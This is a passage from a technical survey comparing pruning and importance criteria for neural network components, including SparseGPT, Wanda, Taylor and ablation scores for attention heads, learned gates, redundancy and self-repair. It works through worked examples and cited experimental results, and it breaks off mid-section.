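SparseGPT applies the formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. Let X be the matrix of the layer's inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each token. If the weights feeding one output change by δ, the squared error in that output is δXXᵀδᵀ. This is exactly quadratic, so the formula needs no Taylor approximation. The matrix XXᵀ is also the same for every output. Its diagonal contains the squared input norms, and its other entries measure how strongly the inputs vary together. (It is a covariance matrix without the averages subtracted.) The score is

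Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where the damping λ is a small number added to the diagonal so that the matrix can be inverted.

Sun and colleagues show how the score reduces to Wanda's. With the damping at zero, the matrix is XXᵀ. Keeping only its diagonal leaves a matrix with entries ‖Xⱼ‖², whose inverse has entries 1/‖Xⱼ‖². The score is then

Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / (1/‖Xⱼ‖²) = (|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖)²

This is the square of Wanda's score. Squaring does not change the order of positive numbers, so the two criteria rank the weights of each output identically under these conditions.

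The off-diagonal entries matter when inputs are correlated. Suppose an output has weights of 2, 2 and 1 on three inputs with norm 1. The first two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with them. Wanda deletes the third weight because it has the lowest score. With the full matrix and no damping, the first two weights each score 2² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.76, lower than the third weight's score of 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon can therefore delete the first weight and raise the second from 2 to 3.8 to compensate. The second weight's score then rises from 0.76 to 14.4.

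SparseGPT's scores depend on the order of the inputs because, as a shortcut, it works through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right and adjusts only the weights further right. In the example, the first weight still scores 0.76, but the second scores 4 because only the weight on the unrelated third input can still be adjusted to compensate. SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns and scores each new block after updating that block's weights.

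### The error behind each score

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, express magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT as ways of minimising different errors. If ΔW is the change in a layer's weight matrix, the errors are:

- **Magnitude:** Σ ΔWᵢⱼ², the sum of the squared changes in the weights.
- **Wanda:** Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖², which weights each squared change by the squared norm of its input.
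- **SparseGPT:** ‖ΔWX‖², the squared error in the layer's output, which includes interactions between inputs. SparseGPT minimises it only approximately.

Magnitude pruning minimises the layer's output error only if all inputs have equal norms and are uncorrelated. Wanda's error estimate is exact when pruning removes one weight per output, but it omits the interactions between weights when pruning removes several from the same output.

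The older criteria make the same simplifications for the training loss. Hassibi and Stork point out that magnitude pruning amounts to assuming that the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix, and Sun and colleagues compare Wanda to Optimal Brain Damage and SparseGPT to Optimal Brain Surgeon:

| Second derivatives used | Aim: preserve the training loss | Aim: preserve a layer's output |
|---|---|---|
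| None | Magnitude | Magnitude |
| Diagonal only | Optimal Brain Damage | Wanda |
| All | Optimal Brain Surgeon | SparseGPT |

Some newer methods add information about the loss to Wanda's score. *Wanda++* describes an earlier score that includes gradients and proposes one that uses gradients from a region of the network.

### Head norms and Taylor scores

An attention head is a block of weights, so in principle it could have a second-order score. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) extends the Optimal Brain Surgeon score to blocks, accounting for interactions between the weights in each block. But one BERT head has nearly 200,000 weights, so the calculation would involve a matrix with almost 40 billion entries. Head criteria therefore use simpler quantities.

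The simplest criterion for scoring a head is the norm of its weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Like weight magnitude, it requires no data. One reason to distrust it is that doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix usually changes the norm without changing the head's output. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) tested the norm on BERT and averaged the results over eight language tasks. Removing 30% of the heads by this criterion lowered the average score from 86.8 to 66.9, while removing the same share at random lowered it to 79.6.

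Michel and colleagues instead use the gradient of the loss L with respect to the mask ξₕ, which multiplies the head's output. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂ξₕ = Attₕ(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)

Mozer and Smolensky used the same kind of slope to estimate a unit's relevance. The Taylor score is the average size of the slope over the calibration examples:

Iₕ = average over x of |Attₕ(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)|

The first-order estimate of a head's importance requires activations and gradients, which one forward and one backward pass per example provide for all heads at once. The estimate ignores curvature and interactions between heads.

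Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because without it, positive and negative slopes on different examples cancel out. In a well-trained model, the signed slopes should average about zero on the training data for every head, critical or not. This is because multiplying a head's output by ξₕ is equivalent to multiplying its output matrix by ξₕ, and at a minimum of the training loss, a small change to any weight has no first-order effect on the average loss. Le Cun and colleagues could drop the gradient from their formula for the same reason. With the absolute value, the score estimates the average absolute change in loss, whereas an ordinary ablation score measures the average signed change.

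Michel and colleagues also divide each score by the norm of all the scores in the same layer. Suppose one layer has two heads with scores of 3 and 4, and another has two with 0.3 and 0.4. After normalisation, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8 in both layers, so the head that started at 0.4 ranks above the one that started at 3. Normalisation preserves the order within each layer but can change how heads in different layers rank against each other, so a study that compares Taylor scores with ablation scores over a whole model should report whether it normalised them.

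### Learned gates

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to keep. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate and fine-tuned a trained translation model to minimise

translation loss + γ · (expected number of open gates)

where a larger γ closes more gates. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of open gates directly, because a count changes in jumps. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random during training. It could be exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between, and training adjusted the probabilities. Most gates ended up almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so at test time they could simply remove the heads with closed gates.

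They first applied the method to the 48 encoder heads of English-to-Russian models. On a standard news translation dataset, removing 38 of the heads reduced translation quality by 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads reduced it by 0.25 points.

The removed heads were not necessarily redundant in the original model, because the rest of the encoder could adapt during fine-tuning. When few heads remained, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track syntax. The researchers kept the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the encoder heads' functions.

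Learned gates also don't score each head in the original model. Each value of γ requires a separate fine-tuning run and gives a set of surviving heads. One could rank heads by the largest γ they survive, but a head removed at one value may survive at a higher one.

### Recent criteria for heads

Choi and colleagues proposed a score in October 2025 that combines the Taylor score with attention entropy. Entropy is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. They rescale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 and compute

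α · (Taylor score) + (1 − α) · (1 − entropy)

so that heads with concentrated attention are less likely to be removed. After pruning half of BERT's heads, the average over the eight tasks was 81.4, compared with 79.5 for the Taylor score alone. With 10% removed, the difference was only 0.1. The researchers tuned α separately for each task and pruning level, and values close to 1 almost reproduce the Taylor score, so some of the improvement may come from tuning. But there is other evidence that concentrated heads matter. When they removed the heads with the most concentrated attention first, BERT did worse than with random deletion at both 30% and 50%.

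*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) scores heads using only gradients. It differentiates the size of the model's output with respect to each head's query, key and value weights, and multiplies the norms of the three gradients to get the head's score. It then removes the head with the lowest score, recomputes all the scores and repeats. With about 20% of its heads left, the paper's BERT model had an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 96.8% before pruning.

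The product can score a head close to zero even if the model depends on it. If a head puts almost all of its attention on one token, small changes to its query and key weights barely alter the attention pattern, so two of the three gradients are close to zero. This could give low scores to heads that Voita and colleagues found important, since their encoder heads that tracked word position put more than 80% of their attention on a single token on average.

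### Retraining and weight updates

Two methods can assign the same scores but leave very different models, depending on what they do after deletion. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and Michel and colleagues do not retrain after removing heads. Optimal Brain Surgeon and SparseGPT adjust the remaining weights by formula, and learned gates involve fine-tuning.

Optimal Brain Damage alternates deletion with retraining, which let Le Cun and colleagues delete about 60% of their digit classifier's parameters with almost no loss of performance. However, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, found that retraining may make a network generalise less well, possibly by refitting it to noise in the training data.

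Researchers can also use a second-order score only to rank connections. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes scoring all the connections of a recurrent network with the layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon formula and removing the lowest-scoring ones in a single pass.

SparseGPT differs from Wanda in both its ranking and its weight updates, so comparing the two doesn't show which is responsible for a difference in performance. Ilin and Richtarik provide a useful third case, because their method, Thanos, uses Wanda's score but updates the remaining weights. They removed half the weights of four LLaMA-3 language models and averaged accuracy (in %) over seven tasks:

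| Parameters | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | Thanos | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.9 | 33.0 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| 3 billion | 60.5 | 37.8 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| 8 billion | 65.6 | 39.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| 70 billion | 71.4 | 42.7 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

In three of the four models, Thanos closed nearly all of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT, and in the 8-billion-parameter model it closed more than half. This suggests that SparseGPT's advantage comes mostly from updating the weights and little from its more elaborate ranking. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Thanos also compares weights across outputs and Wanda does not. On the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, Wanda was slightly more accurate than SparseGPT even without updating the weights.

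## Why can two sound scores rank the same components differently?

The Taylor score began as an estimate of the zero-ablation score, so there is good reason to expect the two to agree. Molchanov and colleagues derived their 2016 version by writing out the change in loss when a component's output goes to zero and keeping only the first term of the Taylor series. Let L(m) be the loss on one example when a single head has mask m and every other mask is 1. Then

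L(0) − L(1) = −L′(1) + ½L″(ξ)

where L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives and ξ is some number between 0 and 1. The left side is the head's ablation score, and the Taylor score is the size of L′(1). If the loss follows a straight line between m = 1 and m = 0, the last term is zero and the two scores have the same size.

Molchanov and colleagues dropped the last term mainly because it takes a lot of computation. They also expected it to be small in networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

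An ordinary Taylor score estimates the effect of zero ablation only, because it multiplies the gradient by the distance from the head's output to zero. If a study replaces the output with its mean instead, the matching first-order estimate multiplies the gradient by the distance to the mean. The ordinary Taylor score could then disagree with the ablation score even if the loss were linear.

How well the straight line fits also depends on where the mask is placed. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues scored the feature maps of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The first-order score had a rank correlation with ablation of 0.924 when the masks came after a batch normalisation layer, but 0.295 when they came before it. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread. The correlation is probably lower before the layer because this rescaling undoes any small change in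 a map's size, making the slope at m = 1 close to zero, but cannot restore a map that the mask has set to zero.

### Curvature

Suppose that lowering a head's mask to m raises the loss by

a(1 − m) + b(1 − m)²

The slope at m = 1 gives a Taylor score of a, while full removal costs a + b. Two heads with different curvature can then change places:

| | a | b | Ablation score | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
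| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Weakening head 1 by a tenth raises the loss by only 0.019, and most of the increase comes as the mask approaches zero. Weakening head 2 raises the loss more at first, but the increase peaks at 0.13 and falls to 0.1 when the head is removed. Neither score contains measurement error. The Taylor score measures the effect of weakening a head slightly, while the ablation score measures the effect of removing it, which is what matters to an engineer who deletes heads.

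Attention is one source of such curves. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a removal when an attention weight is saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in its input barely move it. Suppose a later head gives one token an attention weight of 0.998, and removing an earlier head lowers that token's attention score from 6 to −2 relative to the alternatives. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of 0.02, more than 40 times too small.

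Gradient estimates can also overstate an effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares them with exact patching for the connections between components. It reports an R² of only 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the true effects along the line of best fit. When the activation for one extreme outlier was moved gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the loss curve flattened along the way, as it does for head 2, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

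*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that caused the error (r = 0.04). Zhang and Wang therefore add the second-order term of the Taylor series, computed through the whole network, and use its size relative to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. In the example above, this ratio is |b|/a, which is 9 for head 1 and 0.75 for head 2. Both are well over 0.3, the threshold at which they recommend distrusting the estimate.

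One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient, with a warning ratio of 1.32. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. In three models, the correction usually removed roughly 78% to 90% of the error across several kinds of replacement, including zero ablation.

A second-order formula would be exact for the two heads in the table because their curves are quadratic, but curves in real networks may not be. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the second-order correction overshot on indirect object identification and raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

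### Redundancy

Curvature concerns one component at a time. A different problem arises when the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is still there. Suppose three heads have the loss

4(1 − m_A)(1 − m_B) + 0.3(1 − m_C)

Heads A and B perform the same function, and either is sufficient alone. Removing only A leaves the loss unchanged, because the factor (1 − m_B) is zero, and the same is true of B. Removing only C raises the loss by 0.3. An engineer who must delete two heads and relies on the single-head scores will choose A and B, which raises the loss by 4. Deleting A and C would raise it by only 0.3.

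The slope for A is also zero while B is in place, so the Taylor score and single-head ablation both give the heads 0, 0 and 0.3. Under either method, the two lowest-scoring heads are the worst possible pair to prune. High agreement between a pruning criterion and single-head ablation is therefore weak evidence that the criterion is safe for pruning many heads at once.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of redundancy inside the attention calculation. In its example, a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher knocks out the first position's attention score, the softmax function, which makes the weights sum to 1, shifts the weight to the second position, and the output stays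 at 1. The output changes only if the researcher knocks out both the first and second scores.

The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the effect of that weight on the model's output z, the slope for the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first position, the only other position with any weight has the same g, so every term is zero.

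Pretrained models show redundancy on a larger scale. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Ablating the five strongest induction heads together removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain the heads were thought to provide on repeated random text, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the whole community of heads that communicate with one another removed 97.1% of the gain, while ablating a control set of the same size from the rest of the model removed 2.9%. But the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so this result does little to locate the mechanism.

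Interactions can also make separate scores too high. In four of the models, the damage from ablating the five heads plus the damage from ablating the rest of the community was well over the damage from ablating both together. One would expect this if the two groups depended on each other, since removing either would break the same behaviour and the sum would count that loss twice.

Redundancy can also change during training, even though the architecture stays the same. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M that help to resolve ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads damaged that layer's representations much more than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating just one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

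### Rescoring after each removal

The error with heads A and B comes from using scores measured in the intact model after the model has changed. Rescoring avoids it. Once A is gone, the loss becomes

4(1 − m_B) + 0.3(1 − m_C)

and B scores 4 while C still scores 0.3. The engineer now deletes C and ends up with the best pair. This works equally well with Taylor scores, because the slope for B also rises from 0 to 4 when A disappears.

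Rescoring after every deletion requires many more measurements than ranking the components once. Removing 50 of BERT's 144 heads by ablation takes 5,975 evaluations with rescoring, compared with 145 for a single ranking. With Taylor scores, rescoring takes 50 rounds of forward and backward passes. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compromised by removing about 2% of the original filters between measurements.

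Their experiments show that rescoring is worthwhile. When they pruned ResNet-18 without retraining, both the ablation and Taylor rankings did clearly worse when computed once and kept fixed than when rescored. Retraining narrows this gap. For ResNet-101, a larger classifier, deleting 10,000 filters in one step and then fine-tuning gave an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for gradual removal.

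Handling a score's sign differently can also change the ranking. In the ResNet-18 experiment, Optimal Brain Damage had a rank correlation of 0.901 with ablation but pruned badly. Molchanov and colleagues squared its scores to compute the correlation but used the signed scores for pruning, as the original method prescribes. Components with large negative scores, whose removal was predicted to lower the loss, therefore ranked near the top in the correlation test but were removed first in the pruning test.

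Rescoring can also miss components that are safe to remove only together. Suppose two heads, D and E, have effects that cancel, so removing either one raises the loss by 1 but removing both leaves it unchanged. A procedure that deletes one head at a time will remove every head whose removal raises the loss by less than 1 before it removes D or E, even though removing both would do no harm. Networks do contain components that work against each other.

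### Self-repair

After an ablation, later components often compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with seven billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and the total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer.

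In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to cope with missing parts.

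*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended earlier work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was rarely complete, and its size varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head.

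They identified two causes. One is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and D is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D

If the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. This offset can be especially large under zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the residual stream most.

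The other cause is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The drop is smaller than x because the neuron stops subtracting, not because another component has replaced the head's contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. In their experiments with true and false statements, they varied the dose λ of the signal from the main neurons and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the verdict. They fitted the line

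Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

where ownᵣ is a constant and a negative γᵣ means that the unit works against the main signal. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would not behave this way. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, much less than Rushing and Nanda. One possible reason is that they swapped the signal for its opposite, which need not shrink the residual stream.

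Independent evidence suggests that opposition is normal in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). GPT-2 lacked this pattern, but its heads still show self-repair, so opposition between neighbouring layers cannot be the only source of self-repair.

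The effect on rankings depends on whether the compensation is proportional. In the anti-erasure example, halving the head's output also halves the neuron's opposition, so the slope at m = 1 is 0.3x, the same as the ablation effect, and the Taylor and ablation scores agree. Scores based on the size of the head's weights or output differ from both because they reflect the full x. If compensation set in only after most of the signal had gone, the slope would be close to x, and the Taylor score would differ from the ablation score too.

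Ahmad and colleagues found evidence favouring proportional compensation, but they tested one task and chose the units for their links to words about truth. The response also follows a straight line only up to a full swap of the signal, then levels off. Zero ablation often goes well beyond a full swap.

Even slight curvature can matter when later components nearly cancel a component's direct effect. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect, through later components, of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If curvature makes the gradient overstate the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, and the component may drop far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation causes some of the gradient's worst misses. They reduce the problem by averaging several estimates, each computed with the gradient blocked through a different layer.

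Compensation can also run out as more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more as the removals went on. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of tokens the model would otherwise tend to repeat, grew weaker, and by the tenth removal there was almost no suppression left to reduce. A score measured in the intact model includes this compensation, so it probably understates how much the last of the ten heads contributes once the others are gone.

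The idea of a standing opponent fits the backup heads less well. When the researchers cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, copy suppression weakened, as the idea predicts, but the backup heads barely changed. They had responded to full ablation, so that response must depend on other routes through the model.

### A gradient score that failed on sorting

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) directly tests whether redundancy causes disagreement. Ye trained small transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had three to seven integers. Ye scored the components on lists of eight to eleven integers to see which ones the models needed for lengths not used in training.

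The ablation score was the drop in the share of lists that the model got entirely right. Ye ranked the components by this score and by a gradient score, and compared the rankings in each model:

| Task | Models | Average rank correlation, mean ablation | Average rank correlation, zero ablation | Range across models, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
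| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

The agreement was much weaker on sorting, and the choice of stand-in made little difference. Ye describes the gradient as "actively inversely predictive" in the model where the correlation was −0.18. That is too strong, because with 20 components a correlation has to be about 0.45 from zero before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only three of the ten sorting models had correlations that far from zero, and all three were positive.

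These figures are limited evidence about Taylor scores because Ye's gradient score is not a Taylor score. It is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights. It is not multiplied by the weights or by the component's output, so it does not estimate the effect of removal. For example, the gradient alone ranks a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 above a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.5. Their Taylor scores are 0.05 and 1, and deleting the first weight would probably do very little. Ye cites Michel and colleagues as users of gradient magnitude, but their head score also includes the head's output.

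Ye found that the direction of disagreement between gradient and ablation rankings varied by layer. Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if the gradient ranks it at least six places higher than ablation does, and a "Hidden Hero" if the gradient ranks it at least six places lower. On the sorting task, 21 of the 35 Gradient Bloat heads were in the second layer, and 17 of the 31 Hidden Hero heads were in the last. The average gradient norm was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in scale between layers, and normalising the scores within each layer might reduce it.

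Ye attributes the different rankings to redundancy. Removing one of the overrated components from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye reports that this damage was 14 times greater than expected from the individual removals.

That ratio is inflated, because it compares the damage from several removals with the average damage from one. The ten models have 35 overrated heads, an average of 3.5 each. If the effects simply added up, removing 3.5 components at 3.1 points each would do about 11 points of damage, so the joint damage was roughly four times what addition predicts. Selection also widens the gap, since a component counts as overrated partly because its individual damage was low. And a list counts as correct only if every number is right, so two small disturbances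 may be harmless separately but together make the answer wrong, even if the components do different jobs.

Still, a fourfold excess is large, and in one model removing the components individually did no harm on average, while removing them together cut accuracy from 73% to zero. The redundancy is probably real in these models, but they have fewer than a million weights and are weak evidence about rankings in pretrained language models.

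Ye also removed the two most extreme components of each kind. On reversal, removing the pair that the gradient underrated lowered performance by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the overrated pair. On sorting, removing the overrated pair lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the underrated pair, though the results varied widely between models. An engineer choosing two components to delete from a sorting model would, on average, have done better using the gradient ranking, despite its poor correlation with single ablations.

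## Do the two kinds of score pick the same attention heads?

Few studies report a rank correlation between an ablation score and a pruning criterion for the individual heads of a pretrained language model. Ye's correlations averaged about 0.7 on reversing lists and 0.3 on sorting them, but they come from very small models and a gradient score that does not estimate the effect of removal. Most researchers instead prune heads in the order each score ranks them and compare the damage, or count the heads that two pruned sets share.

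### Why a Taylor ranking beat the ablation ranking

Michel and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2019, on BERT and on an English-to-French translation model. The intact translation model scores 36.05 BLEU. Removing any one of its 96 encoder self-attention heads changed the score by −0.53 to +0.24 points. Eight removals had a statistically significant effect. Four of them lowered the score by 0.31 to 0.53 points, and four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24.

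Michel and colleagues then removed heads from across each model, once in the order of the single-head ablation results and once in the order of the Taylor score. The Taylor order gave better results, which is surprising because the Taylor score only estimates the effect that ablation measures. The ablation ranking even had an advantage, because they measured it on the same test data that they used to evaluate the pruned models, whereas the Taylor scores came from other data.

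Michel and colleagues did not investigate the reason, but the two scores differ in more than the approximation. The ablation score is a change in BLEU or accuracy, which can miss small contributions, while the Taylor score uses the loss. Opposite effects on different sentences can cancel out in the ablation score but not in the Taylor score, which takes absolute values. Michel and colleagues also normalised the Taylor scores within each layer, but not the ablation scores.

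*Self-Attention Attribution* supports the idea that a coarse metric is part of the problem. It scored each of BERT's heads by the change in accuracy when that head was removed, using 200 held-out examples. Accuracy on 200 examples changes in steps of half a percentage point, so all heads whose removal changes no answers get the same score, and the order among them is arbitrary. Pruning by this score worked much worse than pruning by the paper's attribution score, which follows the gradient as the attention weights rise from zero to their normal values. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on a three-way classification task was about 60% with the attribution score and 40% with the Taylor score.

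Neither study ran the most informative test, which would be to ablate each head, average the absolute change in loss over examples, and prune by that average. If this ranking did as well as the Taylor ranking, the choice of metric would explain the 2019 result. If it still did worse, the cause would have to be something else, such as layer normalisation or the way removals combine. Joint effects are large in places. Cutting the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer to its single best head lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU points. Guo and Sheridan rescore the heads after every removal because of joint effects, but Michel and colleagues used both of their rankings without rescoring.

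### How repeatable a head ranking can be

Single-head ablation can produce stable rankings. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured the change in log-probability, a continuous metric. The rankings of all 144 heads on two separate datasets had a correlation of 0.974. If a pruning criterion had a low correlation with a ranking this stable, the difference would be real, whereas a low correlation with the 2019 translation scores could be mostly due to noise.

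The same paper describes a programming mistake that is easy to make and can ruin an ablation study. Removing a head correctly means zeroing its vector before the output matrix mixes the heads together. The mistake is to zero a portion of the attention block's output instead, where every entry contains contributions from all the heads. On a copying task, the effects measured in these two ways had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher who made this mistake would find that ablation disagrees with almost any pruning criterion.

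Outliers can also distort a ranking. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the median loss after masking a head, because masking occasionally makes the loss very large on a few examples.

### Importance by position

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, asked whether findings from interpretability research help with pruning. They used a translation model with 144 heads. Earlier work by Voita and colleagues had found the most important heads in the lower layers of self-attention and in the higher layers of encoder-decoder attention. At each pruning level, Budhraja and colleagues built one model that kept most of the heads in those places and another that removed most of them. They fine-tuned both for 30 epochs and measured English-to-Russian BLEU, which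 was 29.09 before pruning:

| Heads removed | Important places mostly kept | Important places mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Keeping the important places helped at three levels and hurt at two, and the average difference was only 0.04 points. Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting attention heads does not strongly inform pruning.

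The conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. "Important" here refers to a head's location, and the researchers chose which heads to remove within each layer at random, without ranking individual heads by ablation. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning, a model that had lost 60% of its heads at random was at most 0.15 points worse than the original, so even a perfect ranking could hardly have done better. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that the damage right after pruning can be nearly useless for predicting accuracy after retraining.

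In BERT, the location of the removed layers did make some difference. Budhraja and colleagues removed whole layers of attention and fine-tuned the model for ten epochs. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing middle layers did more harm than removing the same number from the top and bottom.

### Ablation against magnitude in reasoning models

Without retraining, the choice of ranking can matter a great deal. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two are Qwen2.5 instruction models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are DeepSeek models of the same sizes, distilled from a larger reasoning model. All four ran in a 16-bit format on more than 500 grade-school maths problems.

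Mishra scored each head by how much mean-ablating it raised the loss on the reasoning tokens. He then removed heads, lowest scores first, until accuracy fell to about half its original value. This took 40 of 336 heads in the smaller DeepSeek model, 44 of 336 in the smaller Qwen model, and 118 of 784 in each of the larger models. When he removed the same number of heads using a magnitude ranking, based on the norms of each head's query and output weights, accuracy was at or near zero in all four models. In the smaller DeepSeek model, which solves 63% of the problems when intact, it was 1.2%.

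Removing heads by one ranking clearly has a different effect from removing them by the other, but the rankings may not differ on many heads. In a preliminary test, Mishra ablated only the highest-ranked head of the smaller DeepSeek model, and accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 2.6%. If a magnitude ranking put this head among its lowest 40, removing those 40 would collapse accuracy even if the other 39 were all good choices. Mishra draws no conclusion from the test because it lacked proper controls, and in the larger DeepSeek model, ablating one randomly chosen head also lowered accuracy by 45 points. He does not report how many heads the magnitude and ablation rankings have in common, which would settle the matter.

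A random ranking would also have been a useful comparison. Deleting 40 of 336 heads at random leaves any particular head in place 88% of the time, so random deletion could well do better than deletion by magnitude if a single head causes most of the damage.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

Ablation rankings can differ from each other just as much. The natural way to score heads on a maths problem is by the loss on the final answer, which the model usually only has to copy from the end of its written reasoning. Mishra found that this loss was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, leaving almost nothing to measure. In the two DeepSeek models, one head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance, and the order of the rest was close to arbitrary.

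Head rankings based on answer tokens and on reasoning tokens had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.35, depending on the model, even though both came from mean ablation of the same heads within each model. Li and Janson found a higher correlation, 0.59, between zero and counterfactual ablation in GPT-2 small.

The choice of tokens also changed how well pruning worked. At each model's half-accuracy point, Mishra compared the accuracy left by the two rankings, drawing new calibration samples five times for the smaller models and three times for the larger ones:

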